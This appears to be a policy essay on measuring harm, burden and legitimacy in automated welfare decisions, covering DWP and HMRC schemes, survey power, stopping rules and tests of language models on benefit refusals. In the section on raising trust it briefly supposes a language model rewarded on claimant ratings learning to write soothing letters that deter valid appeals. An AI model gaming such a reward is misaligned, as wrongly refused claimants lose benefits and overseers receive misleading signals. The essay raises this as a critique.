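Surveys of service users also miss the people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people start a claim and 600 finish, of whom 480 (80%) say the process was fair. If only 40 of the 400 who gave up would agree, the figure for everyone who started is 52%. If the agency then adds a form that drives away another 100 people, 90 of whom think the process is unfair, the share of finishers who call it fair rises to 94%. The number of people who give up can be large. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants for US food aid are turned down because they don't get through the process, not because they are ineligible.

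Surveys can also overstate distress. In the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), 76% of respondents found claiming compensation from the British government distressing or retraumatising. If people with the worst experiences were more likely to respond, that figure is too high for claimants as a whole.

### What people do

Agencies already count complaints, usually as a share of decisions. But a low rate can mean that people are satisfied, that they think complaining is pointless, or that they don't know what happened to them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, cites evidence that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. To find out whether people are satisfied or resigned, an agency could ask a random sample of those who didn't complain whether they had a reason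 to and, if so, why they didn't.

Courts and tribunals publish the share of appeals that succeed. This differs from the share of all decisions that are wrong:

- Overturn rate = decisions changed ÷ decisions challenged
- Error rate = wrong decisions ÷ all decisions

Appeal counts can understate errors affecting people who are less able to appeal. Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong decisions about confident professionals and 100 about people who are seriously ill. If 40 of the professionals appeal and only five of the ill people do, professionals will appear to suffer eight times as many errors. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a former bank manager in Michigan who was wrongly denied health coverage and needed months to get the decision reversed. Someone less used to paperwork might have stopped trying. Agencies can also make disputes harder. *You reap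 what you code* (Child Poverty Action Group, 2023) examines failures of transparency and fair procedure when people try to dispute decisions about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

A high overturn rate is also hard to interpret. Prager's *Lapse of Judgment?*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that appeals have become a substitute for good decisions instead of a check on them. The report's foreword blames vague laws that leave too much to judges. If that is right, some appeals succeed because a judge interpreted a vague rule differently, not because the official made an obvious mistake.

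Early counts of reversed decisions can also be misleading. NPR's *After booting 760K off ACA health plans* (2026) reports that the US government cut 760,000 people from subsidised health insurance, citing fraud and improper enrolment, and later reinstated a small number. The small number could mean that the government made few mistakes, or that few people had yet noticed and managed to object.

Other useful behavioural measures include:

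- Dropout = people who abandon a claim or review ÷ people who start it
- Non-take-up = eligible people not claiming ÷ all eligible people
- Voluntary reporting = changes in circumstances that claimants report unprompted ÷ all changes they should report

None of these measures shows why people act as they do. Someone may abandon a review because she feels humiliated, or because she was cheating. DWP's estimates of savings from counter-fraud work include an allowance for people it suspects closed their claims because of a check, so an eligible person who gave up could count as a saving. Voluntary reporting can look like a sign of respect when people are reporting out of fear.

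### How the process works

An agency can measure its process without asking anyone's opinion:

| Indicator | Formula | Who measures it, or could | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Refusals and suspensions with a specific reason ÷ all refusals and suspensions | Auditors, by reading a sample of letters | A stock phrase may count as a reason |
| Time to reach a person | First attempt to first conversation, including callbacks | US Social Security Administration, in part | Agencies can leave out failed calls |
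| Time to correct an error | Date of repayment minus date of suspension | DWP measures delays to some payments | Averages hide the longest waits |
| Share overturned | Decisions changed ÷ decisions challenged | Courts and tribunals | Leaves out people who never appeal |

DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that claimants later repay. DWP found that the flagged requests it approved had a median delay of one day compared with those it approved automatically. HMRC could not report as much about its suspensions of child benefit. But the median would still be one day if a tenth of these claimants waited two months, so DWP should also publish the delay that the slowest 10% exceed.

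Agencies sometimes stop collecting useful process data. In November 2026, an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many Universal Credit overpayments caused by official error it had recovered. The department replied that it no longer tracks these separately because all overpayments are recoverable (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026). It still publishes estimates of how much it overpays by mistake, but these don't show how many people have had to repay money because of an official's error.

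In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) developed a broader set of indicators for monitoring the software that Kiva uses to recommend loans to lenders. Kiva is a US non-profit that lets people make small loans to borrowers around the world. In workshops, nine Kiva employees considered whether outcomes were fair (distributive justice), whether the process was fair (procedural justice) and whether the system treated and represented people fairly (interactional justice). The researchers used the results to identify measures that staff could monitor and discuss.

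Involving staff makes an organisation more likely to use the indicators. But borrowers and lenders did not take part in the workshops, and they might have chosen different indicators. In Amsterdam, welfare officials designed a careful measure of fairness, but benefit recipients' representatives objected to scoring applicants at all.

### Putting a price on burden

Governments have long estimated how much time their forms take. US law requires federal agencies to calculate the total hours for each form and get approval from the White House budget office. Many European countries use the Standard Cost Model, which the Netherlands developed for business regulation and which converts hours into money. Applied to claimants, the calculation is:

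Burden = people × (hours per person × value of an hour + other expenses)

In 2024–25, DWP reviewed 923,630 existing Universal Credit claims and found 187,800 incorrect, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The review changed nothing for the other 735,830 claimants. If each of them spent four hours and £5 on it, and an hour is worth £12 (all invented figures), the total cost to them was about £39 million. DWP put its savings from that year's reviews at £901 million, so including this burden would barely affect the case for the programme.

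The calculation is more useful for comparing designs. On the same assumptions, people with correct claims spent almost 16 hours for every incorrect claim that DWP found. A model that raised the share of incorrect claims among those it selected from 20% to 40% would cut this to six hours. Better targeting could help claimants as well as the department.

In an audit of needless paperwork, sometimes called a sludge audit, auditors follow a claim from start to finish, time each step and ask whether the agency needs it. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) describes a problem that such an audit might find. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of claimants' other benefits. In some cases it blamed claimants for declaring this income wrongly, although its own records showed what they received. If DWP used those records, it could ask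 claimants one less question and prevent some of the overpayments.

Costing leaves out the harm of losing income during a suspension, and it usually values everyone's time equally. Using people's actual wages would be worse, since it would value an unemployed person's time at almost nothing. Costing also has no agreed price for distress. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant says DWP kept reviewing her claim despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts. One account can't show how common this is, but it suggests counting repeat reviews of the same person, which an average time per review would hide.

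### A plan for the Universal Credit review model

In a review, a DWP agent asks the claimant for documents through her online account. The claimant has two weeks to send them, and DWP may suspend her payments if she doesn't. The agent then interviews her by telephone and either closes the review or arranges a correction. In 2025, the National Audit Office reported that DWP chose claims to review using simple rules or at random, but was developing a machine-learning model to help find fraud and error in Universal Credit claims.

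In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristics such as age, race and disability. DWP's reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

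Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to investigators, so the model could lead to an investigation indirectly.

The National Audit Office's table of the programme's performance covers staff numbers, productivity, completed reviews, the hit rate and savings. A baseline for the new model should add how many correct claims DWP suspended, how long it took to restore payments, and how many people dropped out. It should also count underpayments. A review that raises someone's benefit counts as a hit, but presumably not as a saving. DWP estimates that in 2025–26 it underpaid people by £1.2 billion through its own errors, and that claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own mistakes.

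Interviews can help to choose the survey questions. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. That is enough people to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are.

#### Comparison groups

Claimants the model selects for review may already trust the government more or less than other claimants do. To separate that difference from the effect of a review, DWP could randomly choose some of the selected claims and delay their reviews for a year. The difference in trust between claimants whose reviews were delayed and those reviewed on time would then show the effect of a review. DWP already uses random selection when it tests its advances model, mixing randomly chosen requests with high-risk ones.

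Suppose DWP delayed 5,000 reviews. At the 2024–25 hit rate, about 1,000 of these claims would be incorrect. DWP saved an average of about £4,800 per incorrect claim, so even if it lost all of those savings, the delay would cost £4.8 million, or 0.5% of that year's total savings. Some claimants could build up debt because of the delay, and DWP should agree not to collect it.

This comparison measures the effect of being reviewed, not of being selected by AI, because claimants may not know how DWP selected them. DWP could test the effect of knowing by telling a random half of these claimants that software had selected their claim.

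Comparing the model with the existing rules requires a different test. DWP could divide all Universal Credit claims at random, use the model in one half and the rules in the other, complete the same number of reviews in each, and then compare how many correct claims it reviewed and suspended. Surveying everyone in each half would be a poor test because most of them would not have been reviewed. If DWP reviewed one in ten claimants and each person reviewed lost 0.3 points of trust, average trust would fall by only 0.03 points.

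#### Finding wrongly affected people

People whose claims were reviewed and found correct are easy to find in the records of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Eligible people who lost their benefit because they didn't reply to a review are harder to identify, because DWP never established whether they were entitled to it. DWP could have independent staff contact a random sample of everyone who lost their benefit this way, using several methods, and check their entitlement.

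If DWP ended 10,000 claims for lack of a reply and checked a random 400, it might find that 60 people (15%) were eligible. It would then estimate that it had wrongly ended 1,500 claims, with a margin of error of about 350. DWP already has staff with the right skills. Its *Background information and methodology note* describes how a specially trained team reviews random samples of claims to estimate how much money claimants miss out on through their own errors.

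The sample should also include data on protected characteristics. DWP could test its advances model for bias only by age, one of the nine characteristics that British law protects, because too few claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

#### What a survey could detect

For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a survey is likely to detect is roughly:

Difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ answers per group)

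The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. The figure of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, the results are:

| Answers per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 points |
| 400 | 0.49 points |
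| 1,000 | 0.31 points |
| 4,000 | 0.16 points |

If a fifth of people respond, DWP would need to invite 5,000 people in each group to get 1,000 answers. Asking the same people before and after the review would lower the smallest difference the survey could detect from 0.31 points to 0.25, if their two answers had a correlation of 0.6.

The survey would be much less precise for people whom DWP wrongly suspended. Suppose the test covers 10,000 reviews, 80% of the claims are correct and DWP suspends 5% of those. DWP would then wrongly suspend 400 people, of whom 80 might answer the survey. Comparing them with 1,000 people whose reviews DWP delayed could reveal a difference in trust only if it were about 0.8 points or more. People who miss a deadline may also be ill or already distrustful, so even a difference that large would not prove that the suspension caused it. A small test could therefore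 seriously harm a few hundred people without showing a statistically significant loss of trust.

### Trust changes slowly and for many reasons

Suppose average trust among reviewed claimants falls from 5.0 to 4.2 over a year in which the government also cuts benefits. If trust in the delayed group falls from 5.0 to 4.6, the reviews account for 0.4 points of the 0.8-point fall. The comparison removes the effect of the cuts because both groups experienced them.

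Comparison with the delayed group also removes the effect of any scandal about the reviews, since people in both groups read the same news. The plan could therefore underestimate the total loss of legitimacy. A national survey might detect a wider fall, but couldn't show whether the reviews had caused it. DWP would need both surveys, and they would still leave some doubt.

A loss of trust might also take years to appear, while savings and hit rates will be available within months. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* reports that the department uses pilots to refine new ideas before expanding them. If DWP decides whether to expand the model on early results alone, the trust survey can't influence the decision.

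DWP should ask claimants about trust before the review, a month after it and a year later, but use process indicators to decide when to pause reviews. It could, for example, commit in advance to stopping new reviews if more than 1% of correct claims remain suspended after a week. That threshold is a judgement about acceptable harm, so DWP could defend it even if the surveys never showed an effect on trust. Publishing the threshold and the weekly figures would make it harder for officials to ignore a breach.

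## Putting legitimacy into objectives and evaluations

HMRC's calculated return on its child benefit scheme hardly changed when it suspended an eligible family's payments, because the calculation put no value on what the family lost. An agency can correct this by assigning a monetary value to such harm, limiting it, expanding a scheme only once the harm is low enough, or stopping the scheme when the harm gets too high.

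### Four designs

Let S be a scheme's savings and W the number of eligible families it wrongly suspends.

- **Penalty:** choose the version of the scheme with the highest S − pW, where p is a price in pounds for each wrongful suspension.
- **Hard constraint:** choose the version with the highest S among those that keep W below a fixed limit.
- **Condition for expansion:** enlarge the scheme only if W ÷ N stayed below a set share in a pilot of N enquiries.
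- **Stopping rule:** pause new enquiries if a warning sign, such as calls from claimants, stays above a set level.

A penalty lets an agency accept more harm if the savings are large enough. A constraint prevents this, but it does not reward the agency for doing better than the limit. Constraints work best when officials can check whether they have met them before they act. For example, officials can easily tell whether a claimant has had a month to reply, but HMRC needed months to find out how many of its suspensions were wrong.

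The law already required HMRC to run a pilot, but only to test whether the shared data helped find fraud. In that pilot, 39% of the families whose payments were suspended were eligible. If the approving board had required that share to be below 25%, it would have refused the expansion despite the forecast return of 14:1.

Approval should also lapse if the agency changes the process, as HMRC did after its pilot. The National Audit Office reports that the board now asks agencies once a year to declare such changes. The 2025 rollout went wrong within three months of starting, so an annual check could have missed the change.

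After the March 2026 restart, HMRC limited new enquiries to 50 a week, then to 100 a week from late April. Those limits would have allowed about 1,750 enquiries by 27 July. According to Marks, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 by then and closed only about 650, so it must have expanded again before it knew most of the results.

A stopping rule could have used figures that HMRC already collected. Suppose HMRC had promised to pause if weekly calls exceeded 10% of active enquiries for two weeks in a row. Calls reached 13% and 12% in the weeks beginning 29 September and 6 October 2025. A pause from 13 October would have prevented about 10,200 suspensions, including roughly 6,200 of eligible families. Continuing to pay the other 4,000 families would have cost about £180,000 a week if each had two children.

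A 9% threshold would have paused the scheme in August, after fewer than 1,300 enquiries, but a good threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. A false alarm does little harm if it only delays savings by a week or two. Manipulation is a bigger risk, because an agency can reduce calls by leaving its telephone number off the letters, as Australian officials did during Robodebt.

### The price that cancels the savings

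The 2025 rollout saved about £60 million and suspended payments to 14,400 eligible families:

£60,000,000 ÷ 14,400 = about £4,170 per family

If the average wrongful suspension did £4,170 of harm, the harm would cancel the savings. Deducting an estimated £5.5 million in staff costs from the savings lowers this break-even figure to about £3,780.

For a family with two children, £4,170 is almost 93 weeks of child benefit. HMRC eventually repaid what it had withheld, so many families would probably put the harm of a short suspension well below that. But an average does not distinguish a family that waited a few days from one that waited into the new year and fell behind on rent.

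The average also hides the choices that officials actually faced. They could have run the scheme and still changed parts of it:

| Choice | Savings from it | Eligible families suspended | Break-even harm per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the 2025 rollout at all | £60 million | 14,400 | £4,170 |
| Include Northern Ireland | About £0.5 million | 744 | About £700 |
| Suspend immediately instead of after a month | About £1.8 million | Up to 14,400 | About £125 |
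| Skip the first payroll check | Close to zero | 5,327 | Close to zero |

The Northern Irish figure assumes an average saving of £6,300 for each of the 82 ineligible claims there. The £125 figure assumes that every eligible family would have replied within the month. If only half would have, it doubles. HMRC's later payroll check may have cleared a few ineligible people, so skipping the check may have saved a little money.

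An official who valued a wrongful suspension at £1,000 would approve the rollout as a whole but reject the choices in the other three rows. The marginal case matters because a scheme can pass the test on average even if parts of it do far more harm than their savings justify.

### Raising trust without deserving it

Including perceived legitimacy in an objective is more dangerous than including a count of wrongful suspensions, because a system can raise perceived legitimacy without treating anyone better. In the experiments on police software, any form of explanation seemed to raise trust. If developers reward a language model for writing letters that claimants rate highly, training could favour letters that flatter claimants or make an appeal seem pointless, even if nobody intended this.

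Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and tests two letters. All the figures are invented:

| | Plain letter | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal and win | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 40 | 80 |

With the soothing letter, twice as many people wrongly go without their benefit. Yet trust rises and successful appeals fall by two-thirds, which both look like improvements. The agency would discover the harm only by rechecking refusals that nobody had appealed.

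*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI explanations need safeguards to ensure that they give an agency's real reasons and not a later justification meant to discourage appeals. It adds that human officials' explanations have the same problem. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a stricter standard for advice to decision-makers. The adviser's justification must convince people, which a soothing letter could do, but the adviser must also actively seek as many different counterarguments as possible.

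An agency can reduce the danger by requiring particular features of the process, such as a specific reason and a correct appeal deadline, instead of rewarding trust. But people may be unable to use the rights that the written rules give them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of call centres for US food aid, uses the term "emergent arbitrariness" for unfairness that arises from how a service performs rather than from its written rules. An agency therefore also has to measure whether people get through to the service.

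Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. In the example, trust and successful appeals were both misleading, but an independent recheck would not have been.

An agency can also keep some measures out of training, as exam boards keep their questions secret. This protection weakens with use. If a department tests 20 models on the same hidden questions and buys the one with the highest score, it is selecting for that test even though no developer trained on it.

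### Whether legitimacy is part of alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means making a system pursue the right objectives safely. Abiri argues that legitimacy is a separate matter because it depends on who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people affected accept that right. His main evidence is social media, where platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but many users still questioned why a few companies should set the rules.

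Abiri proposes three principles:

- **Integration:** institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures and regulators, should make the rules for important AI systems. They should give reasons, review the rules on a schedule and respond to petitions for change.
- **Familiarity:** people should be able to find the rules in plain language, see what has changed and predict roughly how the system will treat them.
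- **Contestation:** people should be able to get a prompt, impartial review that can correct both their own case and the rule behind it.

Robodebt failed the last of these, because a recipient could win her appeal while the department continued to use averaging on everyone else.

Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully. By that definition alone, a system that fooled everyone would be legitimate. He recognises this risk and warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing. He also cites a survey in China in which respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it took legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts.

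Legitimacy is arguably part of alignment because people care about how an authority treats them as well as what it gives them. A system designed without regard for that treatment has the wrong objective. Ofqual, for instance, had a legal duty to maintain public confidence, so a grading model that lost that confidence failed at part of its job.

The two views are compatible if one is about how a system behaves and the other is about whether it was authorised. Developers can train a model to give honest reasons, explain appeal rights and leave a decision to an official when the law requires it, but training can't give the model Parliament's authorisation. Even an AI system that served everyone's interests perfectly would lack that authorisation if it had simply taken control.

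*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the question of whether a system should have power over people comes before whether it uses that power fairly. Amsterdam's Participation Council had asked whether Smart Check should have such power.

### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that agencies should presume a system illegitimate if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then decides how to treat her based on that prediction. An example is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and helps determine whether she waits for trial in jail.

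Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data may measure something different from what officials care about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system judges.
- Individual futures are hard to predict.
- The system may work worse for some groups, and adjusting the model doesn't remove the cause.
- Proper explanations and appeals use up much of the promised saving.
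- People change their behaviour to suit the model.

They compared these flaws with eight systems and found some evidence of every flaw in every system, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. They attribute this to secrecy and a lack of research. That may be right, but the weak evidence makes the pattern less certain than it looks.

They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, instead of critics having to prove it harmful afterwards. They provide 27 questions for developers to answer. They also suggest alternatives, including published eligibility categories and lotteries among qualified applicants. They accept that a system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids the flaws without causing other serious harm.

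This argument applies to fewer of the seven cases than one might expect. Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. Smart Check learned from caseworkers' past judgements, and Wang and colleagues treat that as a different kind of automation. They cite the Dutch scandal as a failure of contestability, but their website overstates the model's role by saying that an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents.

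### Testing language models in public offices

Language models can explain a decision fluently, so an evaluation has to test whether the explanation helps. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, three of which covered US public housing, food aid and student aid. It checked whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision.

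In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

When a refusal had several possible reasons, explanations from the most advanced models passed this test 92% to 99% of the time. Explanations from small models that an agency could run on its own computers passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the advanced models' pass rate averaged 84%. Telling models to list every rule behind the refusal helped, but it made the explanations longer.

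Arunkumar V also asked other AI models to judge the explanations. When he asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, including many that wouldn't help. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97% of the time. An agency that only checks whether its letters are accurate could therefore miss most of the useless ones.

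Passing the test doesn't guarantee good advice. When 13 of the models wrote to the applicant directly, following their exact suggestions reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases. Some applicants can't do anything to qualify, and the study didn't test whether models would tell them so.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately AI models answer questions about public services. The researchers used a separate AI model to write 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website, and kept one set private. Without sample answers to copy, 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct and complete answers. Typical answers scored higher, but a minority were very poor. The overall scores don't show how well the models explained appeal rights, where one wrong deadline can make someone lose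 her case.

The models declined to answer fewer than 1.4% of these questions. That isn't necessarily a fault, since every question had an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used questions that a model should decline, and found that larger or more accurate models weren't always better at recognising them. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model will refer the right cases to an official.

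Tests involving social work are less encouraging. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked models to rank people for housing help. Their rankings had almost no correlation with official scores. Both the rankings and the scores were poor predictors of whom caseworkers had helped, so disagreement with the scores doesn't prove that the models were wrong. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace broad themes in a family's case but couldn't correctly identify which notes concerned the agency's goals for the family, especially in complex cases.

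### A sample test case

These studies mainly test what models write or how they rank people. A public office may also use an agent, a model that can take actions such as refusing a claim. Evaluators could test such an agent with a fictional housing application based on the rules in Arunkumar V's study.

In the clear version, the applicant has $120,000 in savings and owns a flat in the city, so two rules bar her. She has 30 days to appeal to an independent panel. In the doubtful version, she has only $90,000 and writes that a flood has made the flat unsafe. The decision depends on whether the flat is fit to live in, which the rules leave an official to judge.

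| Feature | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Change the facts cited in the letter and apply the rules again | The refusal can be reversed in 95% of runs |
| Appeal rights | Compare the deadline, panel and method with the rules | All correct in 99% of runs |
| Consistency | Change the applicant's name and the order of her documents | Same decision in 99% of runs |
| Referral | Check what the agent did, as well as what it wrote | Refers 99% of doubtful cases and no more than 5% of clear ones |

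The agent should have to pass all four tests. If each were worth 25 points, an agent that gave every applicant the wrong deadline could still score 75 out of 100. Evaluators should also check what would happen if an applicant followed the agent's advice exactly. If it told this applicant to sell her flat, the sale would satisfy one rule but put her savings even further above the limit.

The test also needs enough runs to catch rare errors. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 runs, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong letters in every 100,000. The officials it would replace should take the same test, since the agent may still do better than they do.

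### What the rules require

Most legal requirements for automated decisions concern notice, reasons and human oversight. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares them across countries. French authorities must tell people when they use an algorithm to make an individual decision, and must explain its rules on request. Germany has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only when the law leaves no discretion. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of a program that determines who can receive a social subsidy.

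The EU's AI Act imposes transparency and human oversight duties on many public systems that it classes as high-risk. An amendment has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Canada requires an impact assessment for automated decisions. Abiri cites a 2024 White House memorandum that required US federal agencies to consult the public, give notice and provide human review, but the White House replaced it in April 2025.

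There is little evidence that these requirements prevent harm. Ferrari Zumbini notes that Chinese law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but she found no case in which anyone had used the courts to get that information from a public authority. The Spanish ruling shows that such a right can be enforced, but it doesn't show that publishing the code reduced mistakes.

In its impact assessment before the rollout, HMRC predicted that its enquiries would include less than 1% of child benefit recipients who were actually eligible. The prediction was correct, as the eventual figure was about 0.2%. The assessment still failed because HMRC badly underestimated the burden on each of these families.

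### Who should choose the weights

Deciding how heavily a system's objective should penalise wrongful suspensions, or what limit to set on them, is a political judgement, so one can object that unelected designers shouldn't make it. Ferrari Zumbini observes that automation moves official discretion to the design stage. The public may never see the choices designers make.

Moon and Guha show how much such choices matter by comparing strict ranking with fixed shares for each category. In the earlier example with 50 places, strict ranking helped 45% of group A and 5% of group B. Reserving 40% of the places for low-need people would change those figures to about 34% and 16%. The groups would be more equal, but 20 of the 50 neediest people would get nothing, and no accuracy test can determine which result is better.

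Leaving out the weight has the same effect as setting it to zero. HMRC's officials made that choice without any public debate. Abiri would have legislatures or regulators adopt such rules openly, possibly with advice from a representative group of citizens. This would give the rules more authority, but they could still be unfair, as the Dutch childcare benefit law showed. A majority can easily undervalue harm to a small group. Some protections, such as notice before a suspension, should therefore be hard constraints that savings cannot override.

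Politicians may not need to agree on an exact price for a wrongful suspension. On the child benefit figures, any price between £700 and £4,170 would lead to the same choices: run the scheme, leave out Northern Ireland until the data improves, check payroll records first and give families a month to reply. Designers can calculate where a different price would change the decision, and leave elected politicians to settle those cases.
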